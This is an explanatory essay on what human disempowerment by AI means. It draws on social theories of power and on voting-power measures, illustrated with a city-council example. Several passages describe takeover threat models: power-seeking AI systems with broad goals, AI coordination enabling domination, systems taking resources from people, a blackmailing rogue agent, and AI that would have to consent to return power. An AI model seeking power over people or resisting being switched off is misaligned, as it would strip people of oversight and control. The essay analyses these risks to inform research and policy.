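# What human disempowerment by AI means: concepts of power from social theory and how to measure its loss

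## What does it mean to say that AI could disempower humans?

Disempowerment is a loss of power by a person, a group or humanity as a whole. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually refers to a future in which AI systems do and decide most of what people do and decide now, and people have little say in how their societies develop. If such a future were permanent, many researchers would call it an existential catastrophe, a category that also includes human extinction. It would not require anyone to die, and people might be numerous, healthy and rich but still unable to change the direction their societies take.

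Researchers describe two main routes to disempowerment. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own actively seize power. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and private people replace human workers, officials, artists and advisers with AI step by step, usually for reasons that make sense in each case. Humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this slower process and made the best-known argument that it could happen. By October 2026, CBS News had presented the idea to a general American audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

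What people would lose if AI disempowered them depends on what power is, and writers on AI have mostly left that open. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even researchers who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom establish what control is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly states that gradual disempowerment in the military case still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

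### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps. They start with what they call societal systems, chiefly the economy, culture and states, which people influence and which in turn shape people's future. They describe these systems as "fairly aligned" at present. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they apply the word to a national economy as well as to a chatbot. They do not argue that the systems are just or satisfy everyone.

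On this account, two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them on purpose, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. The systems also need human labour and thought, and this dependence tends to make them serve human wants without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and who has money to spend because he or she does useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

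In the third step, AI weakens both supports at once. A strike is less of a threat to a company that can use AI workers. Households that lose their wages have less to spend, so their purchases have less influence on what gets produced. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. As the systems come to need people less, they may drift away from what people want.

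The fourth and fifth steps make the drift worse. Societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Societal systems also affect one another. For example, money buys political influence, which can then be used to make more money. Because of these links, using a healthy system to repair a failing one can backfire. If a government supports everyone who has lost their job, citizens come to depend on the state for income when the state no longer depends on them for revenue.

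The sixth step is the conclusion that if the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, humans end up disempowered and, in the extreme case, may be unable even to feed and protect themselves.

On this account, humans could lose power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because firms and states that insist on keeping humans in charge lose ground to competitors that do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that making individual AI systems obey their designers would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. The main objection is likely to be that companies have owners, who could presumably intervene if they noticed that their firms no longer served them. Power would then pass to a small group of rich humans, not away from humans altogether. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour would probably be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people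 to oversee. Their conclusion about humanity as a whole depends heavily on this forecast.

### Influence, control and getting what one wants

The paper defines disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Elsewhere it refers to losing influence over societal systems, losing control of our own civilisation, and systems that no longer satisfy human preferences. It uses these phrases interchangeably, although they mean different things.

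A person can influence an outcome without controlling it. A lobbyist who shifts one per cent of a budget has influence but not control, which Chin and colleagues define as the ability to set attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Someone who lives comfortably on dividends has plenty of resources but may have no effect on any public decision. People can get what they want without influence if whoever decides happens to want the same thing. And people with influence can still be unhappy with the result, as when a voter casts the deciding ballot for a policy and later regrets it.

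"What people want" can mean their preferences or their interests, and the two can differ. A heavy gambler may prefer another evening at the tables even though going home is in their interest. One abstract of the paper describes AI as weakening the systems' implicit alignment with human interests. The same sentence in the abstract of *Position*, the version for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, refers to human preferences instead.

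These differences matter to the argument. Loss of influence appears in it twice, as a cause of the drift in the third step and as its result in the sixth, with unsatisfied preferences in between. If disempowerment meant only that systems had stopped satisfying preferences, the sixth step would be true by definition. The argument is informative only if influence and satisfaction are separate, and we then have to say how each would be observed.

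### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income, and rapid growth hides the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich on paper, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because producing for humans is no longer profitable.

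In culture, the authors compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and networks are in some ways livelier than ever but who remain marginal within modern states. Absolute disempowerment would mean a culture that people neither understand nor benefit from. In government, relative disempowerment leaves politicians formally in charge, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk, and its citizens as something to manage.

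Whether a relative loss counts as a loss of power depends on what power means. Suppose a group's share of an economy halves while the economy grows tenfold, so the group commands five times as much as before. Its members have gained power if that means being able to buy food, shelter and medicine, but they have lost it if power means deciding what the economy as a whole is for, because that depends on how much influence others have. The paper takes the second view, arguing that humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to ends of its own choosing even if living standards did not fall.

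### The council

To see such differences more easily on a smaller scale, suppose a city elects five councillors, who set its budget every year by majority vote, so any three of them can decide the budget. The finance office drafts it, the councillors debate and amend it, and residents who dislike the result can vote them out.

The council then adopts AI in stages. First, an AI system takes over the drafting and gives the councillors a handful of budget proposals to choose from. Next, each councillor gets an AI adviser, which explains the proposals and recommends one. Some years later, the council creates two extra voting seats and gives them to AI systems. A majority now takes four of the seven votes. Three councillors who agree used to win, but now they lose whenever the other two side with the AI systems. The five councillors keep the right to abolish the new seats by a vote that excludes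 the AI systems.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, describes such developments in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI systems may join the group that decides, as on this council, or shape the options that humans see, as the drafting system does. Elsewhere, institutions may automate humans out of a decision. Boudreaux worries that each act of delegation can make sense while thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

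### What a definition has to settle

To say whether anyone in this city has lost power, we first have to specify whose power we are asking about, what we are comparing it with, whether the loss can be reversed, and what kind of power we mean.

Claims about disempowerment differ in which people they concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in ordinary conversations with AI assistants, looking at a single user in a single chat, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the whole species. In an intermediate case, most people lose power while a few gain it, which a total for humanity would not reveal. In the council example, two councillors who always lost by three votes to two can now win by four to three with both AI votes, so the AI seats have made them stronger. The residents, meanwhile, may lose influence over all five councillors. It also matters who loses power because,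 as the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is not the same sort of event as a loss of democratic control.

Any loss of power has to be measured against a baseline, and choosing one is hard. Candidates include the past, an ideal democracy, and what would have happened without AI. For a person who takes advice from an AI system, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explicitly defines the loss as the gap between what that person could have attained at the start and what they actually attain.

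There is no agreed starting point for measuring a whole society's loss of power. The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* doubts that societal systems were "fairly aligned" before AI. It cites a study of 1,779 American policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Some writers go further and say that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it.

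Much of this is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which needs only some degree of alignment that AI could erode. But the size of the loss is unknown until somebody measures the starting level, which may be low. On the council, too, unelected finance officials were already shaping the options before any AI system did. The councillors' loss is the difference between the power they had then and the power they have with the new drafting system, and it could be small.

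Reversibility is a separate matter from how much influence people have at a given moment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the two things separate symbols. They write *H*(*t*) for effective human agency at time *t*, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They write *Q* for the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that some hazardous AI-related process is under way:

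*Q* = *P*(no permanent loss of agency | the process)

Neither *H* nor *Q* is a calibrated measure, and the authors attach no numbers to them. They use the notation to show that a low *H* does not imply a low *Q*. They define permanent disempowerment as requiring both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or an interruption of control is not enough.

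Councillors who follow their AI advisers on every vote have a low *H* this year. If they can still dismiss the advisers, abolish the AI seats and have the finance office write next year's draft, *Q* is high. Suppose instead that the councillors constantly overrule their advisers, but the city has closed the finance office and no one left on the staff can put a budget together. *H* is then high, but *Q* has fallen. The councillors still have the formal right to abolish the AI seats, but it may be worth very little. Boudreaux gives three reasons why such a loss might be hard to reverse: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

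This means that anyone who predicts a permanent loss of influence has a lot to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when a civilisation collapses, its failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and the same holds for lost influence. Observers could see *H* fall if they had a good enough measure of it, but to assess *Q* they would also need to know which ways of regaining influence remain open.

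The remaining question is what kind of power is lost, and the two best-known uses of "disempowerment" conflict on it. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment as an inability. *Who's in Charge?* defines it by outcomes and expressly not by capacities. Under that definition, users are disempowered to the extent that their picture of reality is distorted, or their value judgments and actions are inauthentic, even if all their underlying abilities are unharmed. A councillor whose adviser misleads her once, on one vote, is disempowered in the second sense but perhaps not at all in the first.

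Social theorists have argued about power for much longer and have not agreed on what it is either. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl tied power to getting other people to do what they would not otherwise do. Others, such as Peter Morriss, start with what a person is able to do, whether or not anyone else yields. Philip Pettit holds that a master who never interferes still has power over the people he could interfere with. Steven Lukes holds that shaping other people's beliefs and preferences is also an exercise of power, so a person may be subject to it and still feel content.

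The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, because a theorist who asks whether power is legitimate, or whose interests it serves, has to take a view on what legitimacy and interests are. Two observers of a council budget meeting could agree on who drafted the budget, who advised on it and who voted, and still disagree about whether the councillors had lost any power.

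## Is disempowerment a loss of ability or subjection to another's power?

Theorists distinguish power-to, an agent's ability to bring things about, from power-over, one agent's ability to get another to do what it would not otherwise do. Someone who learns to drive gains power-to, because they can reach more places without anyone having to obey them. A manager who can make staff come in on a Saturday has power over them. A warning that AI could disempower people might therefore mean that people will be able to do less, or that they will be under the power of AI systems or their owners.

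The English word "power" covers both ability and control over others, but Latin has a word for each. In *Power* (2005), Lukes takes from Spinoza the contrast between *potentia* (power-to), the power of people and other things in nature to exist and act, and *potestas* (power-over), which is at work when one person is in the power of another. Lukes regards power-over as one kind of power-to, since a manager who can command staff can get more done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that the two are different concepts and that no one should try to combine them in one account. On either view, one can change without the other. A new manager gains power over the staff, but they can still drive, cook and look for another job as well as before.

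People can also do things together that none of them can do alone. A workforce can shut a factory by staying at home, while a worker who does so alone loses a day's pay. Hannah Arendt defined power as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert", and other writers call this ability power-with.

Being under someone's power is not always disempowering. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how a team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills, careers and wellbeing. It would be odd to say that the coach had disempowered them. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), Allen more broadly criticised feminist theorists for tending to stress either domination or empowerment, when women's experience of power includes both. Power over others disempowers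 them only if it is illegitimate or unchecked, in which case it is domination.

### Power as an ability

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss argues that power is an ability. People can have a power for years without using it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Morriss warns against two mistakes that follow from forgetting this.

The exercise fallacy is treating a power as the same thing as its use. Lukes thinks Dahl and his followers made this mistake when they equated power with winning contested decisions. A councillor may vote for the winning budget every year without ever affecting the result, and one who has never opposed a budget may still be able to block one.

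The vehicle fallacy is to equate power with the resources that produce it, such as money, status or weapons. Lukes's example is the United States, which had military superiority in Vietnam and postwar Iraq but found that this was not the same as having power there. Measuring human power by adding up the shares, votes and data centres that humans hold would be the same mistake, because owners who cannot follow what their companies do may be unable to direct them.

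In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Keith Dowding argues that we can measure power by resources as long as we measure them relative to what others have, because the power of money depends on how much other people have. A bidder with £300,000 will win a house at auction if nobody else has more than £200,000, but will lose it to a rival with £400,000. On this view, statistics about who owns what are better evidence of disempowerment than Morriss's warning suggests, provided that they compare humans with AI systems. If human wealth doubled while the wealth under AI control grew tenfold, people could lose the power to buy land even though they were richer. But Dowding's idea of a resource includes the rules under which people deal with one another, which balance sheets don't show. To know how much power a shareholder's money gives them, we would still have to find out whether their instructions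 have any effect.

Morriss also distinguishes ability from ableness, which is what someone can do in the circumstances they happen to be in. Suppose four councillors split evenly over this year's budget, so the fifth can decide it, but next year the four agree and she can decide nothing, although her rights and skills have not changed. Her ableness has fallen, but her ability, which covers a range of normal circumstances, is the same. People who can heat their homes only as long as an AI system keeps running the grid well are in a similar position to the fifth councillor in the year of the split. Most worries about disempowerment are about ability, because they concern what people could still do if the AI systems, or their owners, stopped helping them.

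### Domination without interference

Pettit's theory of domination is also about abilities, but those of the party who dominates. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), Dorothea Gädeke quotes his best-known definition, which says that one person has dominating power over another to the extent that the first has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the second is in a position to make. Nobody has to interfere for this to be true. The standard example is Roman slavery. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit describes the Roman view that slaves were unfree no matter how much latitude their masters gave them.

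A master therefore cannot end domination by being kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Pettit asks for external checks, which remove the option of interfering or put it out of the master's mind. Inner restraint would be enough only if it were disabling, like a deep-seated neurosis. This is a hard standard for AI developers to meet. If a company trained an AI system to respect people but the system could still do as it liked with them, they would remain subject to its will. A working off-switch under human control would be an external check of this kind. Training might also count if it made some actions impossible for the system, though that would be difficult to prove.

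The main objection is that this theory implies that domination is everywhere. A strong man could beat up most of his neighbours, and Dowding points out that for any person, some coalition of others could stop them from doing what they want. If all of this is domination, it is an unavoidable part of social life and gives little reason for complaint. Marilyn Friedman proposes to count only actual or attempted interference. But by that definition, a woman who escapes her husband's anger by constantly placating him is not dominated, which seems wrong.

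Frank Lovett, who shares Pettit's general approach, has a better answer. He counts a group as dominating only if its members are ready to act together. The students in a lecture hall could in theory throw out their professor, but no student expects the others to join in. Diners at an expensive restaurant, however, can expect one another and the staff to help remove a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. Whether AI systems can coordinate is therefore important. A million AI systems that could not rely on one another would be like the students, but copies of one model that could predict each other's actions might be more like the diners.

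Gädeke adds that the power has to have social backing. An escaped slave who robs an elderly slaveholder at gunpoint can interfere with him at that moment, but society still treats the slave as property. Similarly, a rogue AI agent that blackmails one person has an opportunity to interfere, but an AI system whose assessments banks, employers and courts all accept has a standing that the people it assesses cannot match, even if it has harmed nobody so far. To observe this kind of domination, researchers would need to look at who can appeal, who can switch the system off, and what happens to people who try, because they would learn little from a record of past harm.

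### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Bales uses the distinction between power-to and power-over to separate three things AI could do to humanity. The first is domination. Bales agrees that highly capable AI systems that controlled armies and economies would probably dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they left everyone alone, so most of the paper is about whether they would use their power.

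Incapacitation is a loss of power-to. People who suffer it can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build a decent daily life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales means the influence of the whole species, so a world ruled by one human dictator would not count as disenfranchised. Bales suggests that disenfranchisement is related to a loss of power-with, since it concerns what humans can achieve together.

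There is a tempting argument that AI would bring about human disempowerment more or less automatically:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So humans will lose power.

The usual reason for believing the first premise is that AI systems with goals will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Bales takes the definition of power used here from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Roughly, power is whatever would be useful to many different agents with many different aims, such as money, factories and computers. This is power-to, and the second premise is false of it. A scientist who cures cancer may become rich and so able to do more, and the patients who recover can do more too.

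The second premise is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But the reasons for the first premise do not show that AI systems will dominate anyone. The argument looks valid only because it uses "power" in a different sense in each premise. Bales describes domination as having a "dual nature" and avoids calling power zero-sum, a claim that would require measuring gains and losses on a common scale.

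To repair the argument, someone would have to show either that AI systems will acquire illegitimate power over people or that they will leave people worse off by gaining power-to. Bales considers both possibilities, assuming that the systems succeed in seeking power and do not care about human flourishing.

### When it would pay to rule humans

AI systems might want power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. Whether they would have these motives depends on their capabilities. Weak systems could not control people, while very strong ones would gain little from human workers and have little to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone", where ruling humans is both possible and worthwhile.

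If AI improves fairly smoothly, some systems will pass through this zone, where they can control people and still need them, although they may have no reason to rule people once they are beyond it. But any system able to control people may already be too capable to need them, in which case the zone does not exist.

Even inside the zone, force may not be the best way for an AI system to get what humans have. Countries often do better by trading with their neighbours than by conquering them. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have other AI systems on their side. If several powerful systems were competing, humans could ally with some against the rest. Trade also gives both parties a reason to keep the peace. Bales cites economists who found this effect in trade between two countries, but they also found that trade with many partners can make war more likely,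 because each country then depends less on any one of the others.

Humans who worked for AI systems for wages might be dominated, depending on what makes power-over legitimate. If it is legitimate only when the powerful party uses it for the other's benefit, these workers would be dominated, because the AI systems would be pursuing their own goals. If the other party only needs to benefit in fact, good wages could make the arrangement legitimate. Bales prefers the stricter view. Critics of the World Bank and of China's Belt and Road Initiative argue that states can also use economic ties to wield power over others, so peaceful trade would not rule out domination.

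AI systems could incapacitate people by taking resources that people need, without giving anyone orders. The crucial premise in Bales's analysis is that some systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and have no natural stopping point. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more land and energy, whereas a stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within a minute needs very little. The Goldilocks zone is irrelevant to this route to incapacitation, since a system might take resources from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it.

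Broadly scoped goals also make disenfranchisement more likely, because a system that aims to reshape the world has a reason to control the world's direction. But humans might lose that control and still have good lives. Bales imagines a future in which people run most of the Earth and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The systems might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about humans, or because humans have weapons that make an attack too risky. People would be free and comfortable but would have no say in most of what civilisation did. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on how bad we think it would be.

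In 2024, Bales concluded that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one assumes very capable systems with unbounded goals, but that the arguments for those premises were speculative. Bales considered only takeover and deliberately set aside the slower route to disempowerment, where the premises look quite different.

### The same three forms without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment can happen without AI systems seeking power or having goals on a galactic scale. Bales concedes in footnotes that many systems with modest goals could together produce the same result as one ambitious system, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field although each insect eats little.

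The Goldilocks zone does not offer any protection either. AI systems that no longer need human labour have less reason to rule people in a takeover, but in gradual disempowerment, people lose the influence they had as workers and taxpayers when their labour is no longer needed. Similarly, trade gives AI systems a reason to treat humans well only as long as humans have something to sell that the systems, or their owners, could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

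Disenfranchisement fits gradual disempowerment best of Bales's three forms. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay rich while their influence shrinks, which is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. What they call absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Domination is harder to place because it is not obvious who would dominate whom. The state is one possible dominator. Pettit and his allies think that a government dominates its citizens unless they can control it. If a government no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour, they would lose one means of controlling it. Domination would then increase even if the government gained no new powers and treated everyone as before.

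Other theorists say that domination does not require a dominator. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as arguing that market forces themselves dominate people, because producers must do whatever is most profitable or go out of business. Companies that must automate or lose to competitors are in much the same position. Pettit and Lovett would reply that markets and institutions help some agents to dominate others but do not dominate anyone themselves. They would likewise say that when a warehouse algorithm sets the workload and cuts the hours of slow workers, who have no way to appeal, the workers are dominated and the employer, not the algorithm, is responsible.

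Morriss would not need to settle this. He separates impotence, the lack of power, from domination, and argues that people have a valid complaint if a different society would have given them more power, even if no one is to blame. Lukes agrees that the powerless need not be victims of the powerful, but thinks Morriss separates the two too sharply. A shortage of affordable housing may come from thousands of uncoordinated decisions by lenders, builders and tenants. Politicians who could relieve it and do not are still responsible, and Lukes counts them as powerful for that reason. If he is right, gradual disempowerment would involve an exercise of power by anyone who could have prevented it, even though nobody planned it.

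People might also gain a great deal of power-to, for example from cheap medical and legal advice. To decide whether they had lost power overall, we would have to weigh these gains against the influence they gave up. Lukes argues that such comparisons always involve value judgments. We say that a judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one who cannot, even if the second can choose from a wider range of lesser sentences, because of what the penalty means to the people in court.

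The city council is a small-scale example of how one form of disempowerment can occur without the others. Giving two AI systems votes on the council reduces the elected councillors' influence, which is a mild, local form of disenfranchisement. It is not incapacitation, since the budgets may well improve residents' lives. It is probably not domination either, because any three of the five councillors can vote to abolish the AI seats, provided the city could still manage without them.

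Now suppose that the council has no AI members but lets an AI system allocate public housing, with no appeal. Tenants are dominated, even if every one of them has a good flat, because they are under a power they cannot challenge. They are still not disenfranchised, since the elected councillors control the city's direction.

Incapacitation can also occur when no AI system holds public office. If data centres outbid residents for electricity, people may be unable to heat their homes, although nobody has ordered them to do anything. The council could still offer a subsidy or limit new data centres. Without disenfranchisement, the hardship would last only if the humans who still had influence were willing to tolerate it.

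## Who gets their way when a decision is contested?

The most direct way to find out who has power is to see who prevails when people disagree about a decision. Lukes calls prevailing in such disagreements the first dimension of power. The second is keeping questions off the agenda, and the third is shaping what people believe and want. The first dimension is a form of power-over, and it appeals to those who want to observe disempowerment because votes, vetoes and amendments leave records.

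Most research on power starts from the definition in Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who waves the same drivers into a side street does have power. Max Weber's older definition, which the website Who Rules America sets beside Dahl's, was the chance of realising one's will even against resistance. Dahl's definition does not require resistance, only a difference in what B does.

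### Dahl's measure

To turn the definition into a number, Dahl compares two probabilities:

*M* = *P*(B does *x* | A acts) − *P*(B does *x* | A does not act)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor makes no difference, so *M* is 0 and the professor has no power in this matter. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative, as when a son reliably goes swimming instead if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

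*M* measures only the amount of power, and a full description also needs its base, means and scope. The base is what A can draw on, such as the right to fail a student, and the means is how A uses it, here by making a threat. The scope is what A can get B to do. Suppose one of the city's councillors has an AI adviser. The base of its power over her would be her trust in it and its knowledge of the city's accounts, the means would be its recommendations, and the scope would be her budget votes. If she supports 90% of the proposals it recommends and would have supported 50% of them without any advice, *M* is 0.4.

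Dahl confined power to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments, so he would not have described the adviser this way. But he did so mainly to keep the subject manageable, and the arithmetic requires only that A can act or not act and that B responds. Dahl notes that *M* does not depend on what A intends, so researchers can measure an AI system's effect on a councillor without settling whether the system has intentions.

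He adds that there must be some connection between A and B, and that A must act first. In his example, the president of the XYZ Corporation seems to run the company because top officials obey every new policy as soon as the president announces it, but the head of sales suggested each policy to the president beforehand. Similarly, a councillor whose amendments always pass might have got them all from her adviser.

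Comparing amounts of power is harder than measuring a single amount. Dahl could get ten students to come to a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer, because scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability can't validly be combined on a single scale. The same difficulty affects any claim that humanity as a whole has lost power in Dahl's sense. If AI systems settled thousands of small matters and people settled a few large ones, someone would have to decide how many small matters equal a large one before comparing their power.

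### Ranking senators

Dahl tested the idea with James March and David Nasatir on the 34 United States senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They wanted to know how much more likely the Senate was to pass a bill when a given senator worked for it. Nobody keeps systematic records of what senators do before a vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves. They compared senators in pairs, using bills on which the two disagreed. The senator whose side the Senate took more often counted as the more powerful. They did this separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy, and only three senators, George, Hoey and Maybank, ranked in the high group on both.

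Dahl saw that this method has a serious flaw. A senator who has no views and votes however he guesses the majority will would top the ranking if he guessed well, even though he has no power over the Senate, which has power over him. Dahl calls such a senator a chameleon, and one who copies a powerful colleague a satellite. If Hoey had always followed George (Dahl had no evidence that he did), Hoey would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

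An AI adviser can also be a chameleon. Suppose the council adopts 98% of the budgets its adviser recommends. The councillors might be following its advice, or it might be good at predicting what they would have chosen anyway. To tell the difference, researchers would need evidence of what happened before the vote, and Dahl doubted that much of it would ever exist. AI may make this easier to study, since a city can store every recommendation and record when a councillor read it. But even a perfect log would not show how the councillor would have voted without the advice.

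### Who governed New Haven?

In the 1950s, researchers who wanted to know who ran a city often asked its prominent citizens. Floyd Hunter gave leaders in Atlanta a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a community project. The answers suggested that a small group made the key decisions. Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between kinds of project. Hunter's results were compatible with the same ten people deciding about taxes, schools and new industry, but also with each matter having its own leaders.

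Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), therefore looked at actual decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' choice of candidates. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals. The most influential people differed from one area to the next. This became known as the pluralist view of power, in contrast to the elitist view that one small group governs.

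A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the best-known objection, that Dahl had overlooked the power to stop proposals from being considered at all. Baldwin replies that they attacked only one of the six working measures of influence in Dahl's book, and that the book discusses political myths, beliefs and issues that never arise. Other critics said that the pluralists' methods had determined their conclusions. Lukes defended the pluralists against that charge, although he became Dahl's most famous critic.

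The New Haven method has a clear advantage for studying AI because it would show if AI systems had taken over a city's budget while people still decided about schools, which a single verdict on "human power" would obscure. But counting successful proposals could badly mislead. The council's drafting system initiates every budget that passes, so it would count as the most influential actor in the city even if it only wrote up what the councillors had asked for.

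### AI as an instrument of power

Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), in *The Machinery of Power*, adopt Dahl's definition but ask a different question, which is how AI helps people exercise power over other people. They leave out power-to and structural power, which is the advantage some people have because of their position in society.

They start from the idea that A usually has to do some work to change what B does. They list four ways to do it: A can restrict B (by making an action difficult or impossible), offer incentives, give instructions, or persuade. Each involves collecting information about B, working out what to do, and then doing it. Older technologies already made this work easier. The United States government took seven years to produce the tables of the 1880 census, but only two for the more complicated 1890 census, for which it used punched-card machines.

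AI contributes most to the middle task, working out what to do. It can interpret images, speech and text, identify individuals, judge whether someone's behaviour breaks a rule, and predict how people will react to different messages. Because these abilities are useful for all four methods, Shevlane and Dafoe call AI a "general-purpose power technology", along with writing, cameras and locks. AI can then increase A's power through any of the three quantities that Dahl could not combine: how many people A influences, how often A succeeds, and how much of each person's behaviour A influences.

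On this account, AI could subject many people to power they had previously escaped, even if no AI system had power of its own. Shevlane and Dafoe say little about who would gain. They also assume that the tool's owner stays in charge of it, which becomes less certain as the tool makes more of the judgments. If an employer lets an AI system decide which workers have broken the rules and never looks at the cases, the employer may be in the same position as the president of the XYZ Corporation.

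### The chance of casting the deciding vote

In a committee with fixed rules, we can calculate a form of influence without observing any decisions. A member is decisive if changing their vote would change the outcome, given everyone else's votes. The usual measure of this influence is the probability that a member is decisive, assuming that each member votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, after whom it is usually named, reinvented it in 1965 (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*).

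The measure is useful because a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to their influence. Napel imagines three members with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so the member with 15% has as much influence as the one with 48%.

On the council with five human members, a councillor decides the budget if the other four split two against two. Those four can vote in 16 ways, of which 6 are even splits, so the councillor is decisive with probability 6/16, or 0.375. The budget's chance of passing is 11/16 if she votes yes, because it then needs two of the other four votes, and 5/16 if she votes no, because it then needs three. The difference between these chances is also 0.375. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) defines voting power as a difference of this kind, which has the same form as Dahl's *M*.

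Now suppose that two of the five seats pass to AI systems that always vote together. Humans still hold a majority, but the pair decides the outcome whenever the three humans disagree, which happens in 6 of the 8 ways they can vote, or with probability 0.75. A human is decisive only if the other two humans both vote against the pair, which happens with probability 0.25.

The humans lose influence here only because the AI systems vote together. If the two voted independently, every member's influence would still be 0.375. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's observation that joining a coalition generally helps those inside it and hurts those outside. The humans could also form a coalition, since three councillors who always voted together would win every time and the AI pair would never be decisive.

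In the earlier version of the story, the council keeps all five councillors and adds two seats for AI systems, so a majority takes four votes. Each human's probability of casting the deciding vote again falls from 0.375 to 0.25. Half of that fall comes from enlarging the council and half from the AI systems voting as a pair.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a second well-known measure in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). It assumes that members support a proposal one after another, with every order equally likely, and it credits the member whose support completes the majority. With three humans and an AI pair, the pair is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. It completes the majority if it comes second or third, so it gets 1/2, and the humans get 1/6 each.

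| Council | Each human (Banzhaf) | AI pair (Banzhaf) | Each human (Shapley–Shubik) | AI pair (Shapley–Shubik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 0.375 | – | 1/5 | – |
| Three humans, AI pair in two of the five seats | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Five humans, AI pair in two added seats | 0.25 | 0.625 | 2/15 | 1/3 |

Felsenthal and Machover (2004) argue in *A Priori Voting Power* that two different ideas lie behind measures of voting power. One is influence over the outcome, and the other is the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect, for instance in a bargain over public money. Napel associates the Shapley–Shubik measure with bargaining, because the member whose support completes the majority is the one the others most need to win over with concessions. Influence over the outcome is more relevant to disempowerment, and the Banzhaf measure is the simpler guide to it.

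The loss of influence is bigger than the loss of success. Under the same assumptions, a councillor on the all-human council is on the winning side 69% of the time, and this falls to 62.5% after the AI pair arrives. Someone with no influence would still win half the time by luck. Residents or councillors who only counted how often they got the budget they wanted might notice very little.
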